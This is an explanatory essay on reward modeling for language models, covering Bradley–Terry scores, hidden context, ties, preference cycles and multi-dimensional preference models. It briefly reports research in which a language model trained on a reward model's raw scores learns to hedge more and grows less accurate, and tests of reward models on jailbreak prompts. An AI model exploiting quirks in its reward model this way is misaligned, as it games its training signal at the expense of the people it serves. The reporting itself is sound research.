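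B scores highest because it beats C so heavily. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and these changes cancel out only when every response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. If one response scores higher than another, its predicted win rate is higher against any third response and above 50% against the other, so its average is higher too. The scores therefore rank the responses by average win rate, which puts B first at 70%, A second at 57.5% and C last at 22.5%.

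That average is the Borda count, named after an old voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks alternatives by Borda count when the data contains every pair equally often. Real datasets rarely do, and then a response's rank also depends on which others it was compared with.

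### What the average hides

None of this requires any annotator to be inconsistent. Suppose 100 annotators each have a fixed ranking of the three responses.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C |
| 40 | B, C, A |
| 5 | B, A, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |

Counting them gives exactly 55%, 60% and 95%. A might be a jokey answer that half the annotators love and 40 of them can't stand, while B is a plain one that almost everyone finds acceptable. Each annotator could be scoring every response on a private scale, without regard to the one it is paired with. Pooling annotators who disagree is therefore enough to make Bradley–Terry scores fail to fit a dataset, so a poor fit is not evidence that the value of a response depends on what it is compared with.

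Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is which annotator made the choice. It could also be the annotator's mood or the instructions they were following.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 20% of users gain 10 units of benefit when a response mentions the grants and the other 80% lose 1 unit, mentioning them is better by an average of 1.2 units per user. But 80% of comparisons favor the response that leaves the grants out, so its Bradley–Terry score is 1.39 higher. With only two responses, the scores fit these preferences perfectly and accurately measure how many people prefer each response, but they are a bad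 measure of how much good each response does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average benefit if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The jokey answer breaks that condition because it divides people more than the plain one does. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only which response won can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. This result leaves open whether average benefit is the right target, and they themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

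Another awkward consequence of the link to voting is that annotators can gain by lying. If 30 of the 50 annotators who rank the responses A, B, C claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 70% to 55%, and their favorite, A, wins with 57.5%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. All three models produce one number per response, but those numbers measure different things, and it is hard to say what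 the mixed model's number measures.

To fix this, they have the model output a range of possible scores for each response and judge the response by the low end of that range. The best version cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary mixed model. The range still depends only on the prompt and the response, so it is an intrinsic value made of more than one number.

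### Order without amounts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what must be true for the score to be a real utility. Every response must have a fixed true utility. Each annotator must add a personal bias to the utility of each response and pick the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow the standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that a neural network trained on enough comparisons converges to the true utilities, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that each response has a fixed true utility, so it can't show that one exists.

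The assumption about bias also determines the unit of the score. A score difference of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response, whatever their reason. A typo that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger score difference than a serious factual error that few annotators catch.

Sun and colleagues think that developers can do without the amounts. They propose that a reward model should aim for order consistency, which means that whenever one response is truly better than another, its score should be higher:

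$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned score and $r$ the true one. Any learned score that puts responses in the same order as the true score passes this test, even if the gaps between scores differ. The correct order is enough for best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the sizes of the score differences. Raising the top score from 2 to 10, for example, keeps the order the same but produces a very different language model.

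If only the order matters, the Bradley–Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues suggest splitting up the pairs, labelling each response a winner or a loser, and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label, with its log-odds as the score. With equal numbers of winners and losers for each prompt, a perfect classifier's log-odds are the log ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived. In the example with A, B and C, the classifier learns the win rates, whose log-odds are 0.30, 0.85 and −1.24, so B again scores highest. The scores still depend on the opponents, because a mediocre response compared only with bad ones is labelled a winner.

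They compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets. An existing "golden" reward model labeled the pairs instead of people, with random errors that were more frequent when its scores for the two responses were close. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden model scored the pick. Classifiers did better in general and degraded less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels probably have a higher error rate than that. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% if they all made independent mistakes at the same rate.

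### Scores on different prompts

Comparisons only determine the difference between two scores if some chain of comparisons connects the responses. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. If the scores are stored in a lookup table, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B won't change the predictions for the compared pairs. Using a neural network reduces this problem, because it has to score similar texts similarly, but doesn't eliminate it.

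Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can make nearly the same predictions about the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following data. Two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the test, and models trained on them reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. A third dataset, SHP, had smaller gaps between scores but much higher connectivity, and models trained on it reached 78.4%. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy means agreement with that model.

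In ordinary preference data, no comparisons link responses to different prompts, so each prompt's scores can have their own arbitrary constant. Sun and colleagues propose adding comparisons between prompts. For example, an annotator might judge whether an answer about the sky is a better response to its prompt than a goldfish poem is to its own. The two prompts' constants don't cancel in such a comparison, and with enough such comparisons, only one constant for the whole dataset remains arbitrary.

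Sun and colleagues had a different reason for comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so it is hard to tell which is better. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

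These results are weaker evidence about human annotators than they look. The golden model gives every response a number, so it can compare a poem with a physics answer by subtracting. A person might not be able to make that comparison reliably, or might just prefer the response to the more interesting prompt. If the golden model learned from comparisons within prompts, its scores for different prompts are offset by arbitrary amounts. And picking the best of 500 responses to a single prompt doesn't test whether scores on different prompts are comparable. So the experiments support using comparisons across prompts to get cleaner labels, but they don't show whether people could use them to build a common scale.

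### From "better" to "good enough"

Even a scale shared by all prompts would have no fixed zero. Suppose someone asks for a safe dose of a drug and the language model writes four responses, all of them dangerous. Annotators can still rank the four, and the reward model can score one highest. Four safe responses could have produced the same preferences and the same scores. Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring response in either case, even if it is dangerous.

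The obvious fix is to ask annotators whether a response is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does this by adding an outside option, which lets the annotator reject all the responses. The method comes from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among several options. If rejecting everything has a score of 0, the probability that the annotator picks response $y_i$ is

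$$P(y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. With two responses that score 1 and 0, the annotator picks the first 58% of the time, the second 21% of the time, and neither 21% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores now changes the predicted rate of rejection, so the data does fix the zero. A score of 0 means that an annotator who saw only that response would accept it half the time. A system with such scores could keep sampling until something scores above zero, or admit that it has no good answer.

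The formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which fails for near-copies. It predicts that an annotator who sees one response with a score of 0 will reject it half the time, but that an annotator who sees the response and a copy of it will reject both only a third of the time. Yet anyone who dislikes the original should dislike the copy just as much. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* accepts the assumption as a tolerable approximation and notes that similar alternatives would need a more complex model.

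The zero point also differs between prompts, because people tolerate more imperfection in some contexts than in others. If a limerick and a drug dose both score 0.5, each is somewhat better than the minimum people would accept for its prompt, but they are not necessarily equally good, and improving one may be worth more than improving the other. To make trade-offs between prompts, developers may need cardinal data, meaning judgments of how much better one response is than another on a scale that all prompts share.

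### Equally good responses

If a score measures a response's own quality, two equally good responses should get the same score. Ordinary training data contains little that would teach a model this, because developers tend to discard pairs of similar quality. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's annotators rated each preference on a four-level scale of strength. The developers merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences.

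Forcing annotators to pick a winner can also distort the scores. Suppose 50% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B, and 40% see no difference. If the undecided annotators flip a coin, A wins 70% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry puts it 0.85 ahead. A standard extension of the model allows for ties by requiring a response to be better by some margin to win. Fitted to the original answers, that version puts A 1.10 ahead. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues more generally that when people's preferences include ties, a model trained on forced choices gets the strength of preference wrong.

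Liu and colleagues keep ties and weak preferences in the training data. In their loss, a clear win for response A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and "slightly better" as 0.75. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together. In their experiments, the finer labels gave more accurate reward models, and replacing some of the clear preferences with ties helped too. They also prove that if the labels are right on average, the finer ones lead to the same ideal scores as plain wins and losses, with less noise. So "slightly better" still measures how many people would prefer the response, not how much better it is.

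Existing reward models are bad at recognizing when responses are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. The reward model Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3, but gives Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, gets −18.8, so a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

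RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, has a "Ties" subset made of such prompts, each with at least one correct response and at least three incorrect ones. Accuracy makes up 60% of the result and requires every correct response to outscore every incorrect one. The margin makes up the other 40% and requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct responses score 5, 6 and 8 and the highest-scoring incorrect one scores 1, the gap is 4 and the spread is 3, so the model passes. Both parts use only differences between scores on one prompt, so the missing zero doesn't matter.

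Viswanathan and colleagues consider this too lenient, because a reinforcement learning algorithm can exploit a difference between two correct responses even when it is smaller than the gap. They measure discriminative ability and specificity separately. Discriminative ability is how often a correct response clearly outscores an incorrect one. Specificity is how often the scores of two equally good responses differ by no more than 10% of the range of scores for that prompt. They tested four popular reward models, first with their raw scores and then after grouping similar scores together.

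| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Specificity, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

The raw scores separate correct from incorrect responses very well, but they match for responses labeled equal less than half the time. However, the researchers decided which responses were equal, and they labeled all the incorrect ones equally bad. Many people might prefer "Djokovic" to "Farah" because they have heard of him. A reward model that learned this preference would predict people's choices correctly but still be wrong about which answer is more correct.

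To measure how much each score varies, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model several times with a few of its units randomly switched off. They group responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, then give each group a whole number based on its rank.

Score differences between equally good responses affect training. In one experiment, 20% of the preference pairs used to train a reward model favored answers with hedging words such as "possibly" over equally correct answers without them. A language model trained on the reward model's raw scores hedged increasingly often and got worse at the task, while one trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate. With the four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers count none of the other 14 as a significant loss.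 All of these training runs used the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and a few collapsed, some with raw scores and some with grouped scores.

Grouping also makes the reward that the language model learns from depend on the other responses in the batch, even though the reward model still scores each response separately. Suppose two responses fall into neighboring groups and get rewards of 1 and 2. If the batch also included a response whose score fell between theirs and formed its own group, they would get 1 and 3.

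## Preference cycles and where they come from

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce a preference cycle. A short calculation on the preference probabilities detects when no set of scores fits them, which can happen even without a cycle.

### The cycle sum

Write $\ell(A,B)$ for the log-odds of A over B. Since Bradley–Terry log-odds are score differences, adding them up around three responses gives

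$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A)=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total, called the cycle sum, is zero for any set of scores. If the cycle sum is not zero, no set of scores fits the comparisons.

The reverse also holds. Suppose annotators have compared every pair and every triple has a cycle sum of zero. Give C a score of 0, and give every other response a score equal to its log-odds against C. Since $\ell(C,A)=-\ell(A,C)$, the zero sum rearranges to

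$$\ell(A,B)=\ell(A,C)-\ell(B,C)$$

and the right-hand side is A's score minus B's. The same argument works for every pair.

Annotators often compare only some of the pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can then fit the preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. If annotators compared only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, no three responses were all compared with each other, but the log-odds around the loop of four must still sum to zero for scores to fit.

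*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple case where the sum isn't zero. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds are 2 to 1 every time, so each log-odds is log 2 (about 0.69) and the cycle sum is 3 log 2 (about 2.08). If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, a scalar model does best by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693. Predicting the true probabilities would lower the loss to 0.637, but no scalar model can do that, however many comparisons it is trained on.

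If one pair is missing from the data, the scalar model does learn a ranking, but the ranking depends on which pair is missing.

| Pairs in the data | Learned ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A over C, 0.80 | 0.33 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B over A, 0.80 | 0.33 |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C over B, 0.80 | 0.33 |

In the first row, A scores log 2 above B, and B scores log 2 above C. A is therefore 2 log 2 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1. This prediction is badly wrong, but the training loss doesn't reveal the error because the scores fit both observed pairs perfectly. Even if annotators do compare C with A, but only half as often as the other pairs, A still comes first, and the model predicts that it beats C 58% of the time.

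### A non-zero sum without a cycle

Every cycle has a non-zero sum, because all three log-odds have the same sign. But many preferences without a cycle also have a non-zero sum. In the earlier example of the jokey answer, annotators chose A over B 55% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The cycle sum is 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.41, or about 2.74. That is further from zero than 2.08, even though A beats both of the others and there is no cycle. The sum measures how far the preferences are from fitting one score per response, and they can fail to fit without forming a cycle.

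A developer who only needs the scores to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair can use a weaker condition. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no cycle, provided no pair is exactly tied. They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

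Bradley–Terry training won't necessarily find such scores, though, which is why the jokey answer came second.

### People who disagree

The best-understood source of cycles is pooling the preferences of people who rank responses differently. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has an example with three people, each of whom gives every response a fixed score.

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
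|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Pooling their choices gives a cycle in which two of the three people support each preference, though each person's own ranking is consistent.

If the three people were using the same scale, the responses would be equally good on average, and the cycle would be no help in choosing which one to return.

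How often pooling causes a cycle depends on what share of people hold each ranking. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu, Long and colleagues drew the share of annotators holding each ranking at random. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle, but no one has observed this rate in people.

For $n$ responses and at least three annotators, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

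where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The simplest version assumes that each annotator picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. A more general version lets some responses tend to rank higher than others, within limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

The bound approaches certainty quickly because the number of triples grows fast. If three annotators rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Eight responses contain 56 triples, and 100 responses contain 161,700, of which about 9,000 would form cycles. So a large set of responses can be almost certain to contain a cycle even though 94% of its triples don't. Real annotators, such as InstructGPT's, agree more often than random ones, who would agree on half of all pairs.

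Some cycles make no difference to the choice of response. In another example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. Best-of-N sampling should return the fourth, and scores fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would put it first. But under the random model, such an overall winner becomes less likely as the number of responses $n$ grows, and with three annotators its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

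### One judge with several rankings

A single language model can behave like a group of people who disagree. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

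The researchers tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, not just a poor Bradley–Terry fit. This condition requires that whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. It must hold if each item has one score and the noise is independent and equally large for every item. Three win rates of 60% satisfy it, although they don't fit Bradley–Terry. The example with the jokey answer violates it, because A would have to beat C at least 95% of the time but does so only 60% of the time.

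Violations were larger than sampling noise could explain for nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Some were outright cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings. In their statistical model, the language model follows ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and sometimes flips a coin instead:

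$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ gives the scores behind ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability of a coin flip.

A judge that alternates between two rankings can produce a preference cycle if it holds one more firmly than the other. Suppose that 40% of the time a judge ranks the responses A, B, C, with a gap of 4 between neighboring scores, and 60% of the time it ranks them C, B, A, with a gap of 1. Overall, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and C beats A 53% of the time. The firmer ranking decides A against B and B against C, because the judge is less sure about those pairs when it uses the other ranking. A and C are further apart, so the judge is surer of C even under the weaker ranking, and it uses that ranking often enough for C to win overall.

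The number of rankings that best fits the data varies a lot by model and task. On the car dilemmas, it was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, and 2.57 for pooled human answers. On jokes, it was 3.12 for Gemma 4 31B. The figures aren't whole numbers because a ranking that a model rarely follows counts for less.

The estimate was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. A single ranking with coin flips can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, so switching between rankings can't explain the violations in those eight. Chawla and colleagues claim that the models' choices look as if they came from several rankings, but make no claim about what happens inside the models.

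### Uneven attention

Annotators may also agree on what is good but look harder at some pairs than at others. Xing describes the log-odds of A over B as

$$\ell(A,B)=\eta_{AB}+\beta_{AB}\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

where $R$ is the value an annotator would give each response after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the pair gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency to choose one of them, perhaps because it comes first or looks tidier. If the annotators barely read two responses, their choices will be close to 50–50 even when one is much better.

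Xing gives an example without defaults, in which A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Then A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but Bradley–Terry training ranks B first.

Uneven attention can't produce a cycle alone, because without defaults the better response never loses the majority, but it can when combined with a default. Suppose A, B and C still have values of 2, 1 and 0, and C has attractive formatting that adds 0.5 to its log-odds in every comparison. Annotators pay full attention when comparing A with B and B with C, but only a tenth as much when comparing A with C. Although the true values and the appeal of the formatting stay the same throughout, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and C beats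 A 57% of the time.

The evidence that attention varies is indirect. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded to a given difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive. But the task tested eyesight, and Xing's measure of sensitivity combines attention with effort and visual acuity.

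Xing also looked for the predicted misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and it produced a figure as high as 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

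These human votes compare language models, each of which wrote many responses to many prompts. Suppose each row of the three-person table is instead a language model whose responses have that row's three scores equally often. A random response from A then beats one from B in five of nine pairings, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses this example, a version of a well-known puzzle about dice. So language models can form a cycle even when every response has one fixed score that everyone agrees on. Xing accepts that pooling each model's responses could explain the Arena result as well as attention could.

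### Random error

The simplest explanation is that judges make mistakes. Suppose A really is better than B, and B better than C, and a judge gets each comparison right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the judge gets only A against C wrong, or gets only A against C right, so its probability is

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

A judge that picks the better response in 90% of pairs produces a preference cycle in 9% of triples, and a judge that picks at random produces one in 25%.

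*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the cycles it found in LLM judges to random error. Each judge compared every pair among four responses to a prompt from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0% of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 8.2%. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts. The paper also gives a maximum of 6.7%, which is lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's rate but matches the highest rate in the paper's comparison of four judging prompts.

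A small amount of random error could produce these rates. Ignoring ties, independent mistakes in about 2.3% of comparisons would give cycles in 6.7% of groups of four. But with the prompt that gave the 6.7% rate, the judge disagreed with the benchmark's labels 14.3% of the time. If random error does explain the cycles, most of the judge's mistakes must be consistent with each other, so they don't create cycles.

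A low cycle rate can accompany less accurate judgments. Another prompt lowered the rate to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. The researchers explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues then removed the verdicts that conflicted with the best overall ranking and trained a language model on the rest. It scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% for training on plain win rates. An improvement would be expected if the removed verdicts were mostly mistakes, but scores varied by about a point between repeated runs. They acknowledge that some cycles may be genuine, for example when responses excel in different ways, and that their method would then discard valid preferences.

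### Measured rates

The highest cycle rates come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which tested three LLM judges on long answers to questions. It had each judge make every comparison three times and took the majority verdict. It tested only triples in which a cycle was still possible after two verdicts, so a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle half of the time. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7% of these triples, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2%, and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%.

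Asking the judge three times should remove some random error, but the researchers set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies, so at zero the judge gives nearly the same output each time and will repeat most of its mistakes.

| Source | Who judged | What they compared | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | People, pooled | Language models | Variation in log-odds that no scores fit | 4.2%, against 2.5% from noise |
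| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | LLM judges | Four responses per prompt | Prompts with at least one cycle | 5.0% for GPT-5.2, 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Jahan and colleagues | LLM judges | Three answers per question | Testable triples that cycle | 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% |

The percentages count different things, so they can't be compared directly. Only Xing's figure concerns people, and it isn't a rate of cycles. None of these figures shows how often one person would produce a cycle when comparing responses in pairs.

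Much human preference data can't reveal preference cycles because of how it was collected. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the responses, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Most of the human preferences that Jahan and colleagues collected come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred comment is the one with more votes. Each comment has a single vote total, so these preferences can't form a cycle either. Finding a cycle in one person's preferences among three responses requires that person to judge all three pairs separately.

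### What a richer representation exposes

Whether disagreements affect a reward model also depends on which responses it can distinguish. The network turns each response into a list of features, called its representation, and computes the score from those features, so two responses with the same features must get the same score.

Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable loss into two parts. Write $\bar p$ for the true preference between two responses, pooled over annotators. Write $\tilde p$ for the average preference over all pairs that look the same to the model, and $\hat p$ for the probability that its scores predict. Then

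$$\text{avoidable loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. The embedding loss is information that the representation throws away. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation preserves but the scores don't match.

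Suppose the features can't distinguish A from C in the two-in-three cycle. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so on average they beat B half the time. This averaging removes the cycle, and equal scores fit the averaged preferences exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle remains and the agreement cost is 0.057.

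Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost has a lower bound that grows with the square of the cycle sum, so preferences without a cycle can add to it too. They also prove that richer features never increase the average squared error from merging responses. Their result about cycles is weaker, because it shows only that a lower bound on the frequency of cycles can't fall as the features get richer. The actual frequency might.

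They tested the trade-off on synthetic preferences and on human ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and the researchers conclude that the richest representation can be a bad choice.

In the example above, though, the richer features only moved loss from one part to the other, leaving the total unchanged. If a richer representation keeps everything the coarser one recorded, the lowest achievable loss can't be higher, because the scores don't have to depend on the extra detail. When the total rises, the fit is probably imperfect or the richer representation dropped something the coarser one recorded. The agreement cost is still useful to know because, with the best-fitting scores, it is the part of the loss that further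 training of a scalar model can't remove.

### What a cycle says about the basis of the verdicts

If a cycle persists over repeated comparisons, the verdicts can't all have come from one fixed score per response plus independent noise. But the cycle doesn't show that a response's value depends on which response it is compared with. The same two-in-three results could come from three people with fixed scores, from one judge that switches between rankings, or from a majority rule applied to fixed marks for accuracy, clarity and brevity.

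Chawla and colleagues found violations of transitivity even in the tasks about cities and isotopes. A city's population is one number, and it doesn't depend on which other city is in the question. Populations therefore can't form a cycle, so the violations must come from how the models judge.

The votes alone can't settle the matter. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed preferences exactly. Someone who believes that each response has a fixed quality can therefore always attribute a cycle to the annotators' defaults.

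Knowing who cast each vote helps explain a cycle more than collecting additional votes does. In the three-person table, the cycle disappears when the votes are separated by person, and each person's choices fit their own set of scores. If one person's choices still formed a cycle after many repetitions, disagreement between people could not be the cause.

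## Reward models that can represent cycles

Some reward models can reproduce preference cycles. The most direct design takes two responses together and predicts which one is preferred. Two newer designs process each response separately, as a scalar model does, but assign it several numbers instead of one.

### Reading both responses together

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get a prediction from a pairwise preference model. Some developers put separators between the prompt and the two responses and train a small layer on the model's final internal state. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* instead tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries, asks it to answer 1 or 2, and uses the model's raw score (logit) for one chosen answer as the log-odds.

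Neither method restricts which probabilities the model can learn. For the two-in-three cycle, a pairwise model can learn 67% for all three pairs, whereas the best scalar model predicts 50%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the pairwise model's predictions don't depend on how often annotators compared each pair. The correct prediction for A against B is the share of people who prefer A, and more comparisons with C don't change that share. This holds for a flexible enough network with unlimited data, but with less data the model will be less accurate on pairs that annotators rarely compared.

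The drawback is still that the order of the responses affects the output, because a language model reads from left to right and processes the second response in light of the first but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order during training. Averaging the log-odds from both orders fixes this but doubles the number of evaluations. For example, if A's log-odds of winning are 1.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.8, or a 69% chance that A wins.

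### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues propose, reads one response at a time and returns a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In the smallest version the list has two numbers, so each response is an arrow on a flat plane. If A's vector is $(a_1,a_2)$ and B's is $(b_1,b_2)$, the log-odds of A over B are

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1=v_A^\top\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{bmatrix}v_B$$

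The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. Swapping A and B therefore flips the sign of the log-odds, so their order can't affect which one the model prefers, and a response has even odds against itself. The model splits a longer vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a separate plane, and adds up the results.

Ordinary scores are a special case in which every response's second number is 1. The scattering answer from earlier then has the vector (2, 1) and the "and stuff" answer has (1, 1). The log-odds are 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, the same as the difference between their scores.

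To make a cycle, give A, B and C arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

$$v_A=(1,\,0),\qquad v_B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

For arrows of length 1, the log-odds that A beats B equal the sine of the angle from A to B. That angle is 120 degrees and its sine is 0.87, so A has a 0.70 chance of beating B. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so B has the same chance of beating C, and C has the same chance of beating A.

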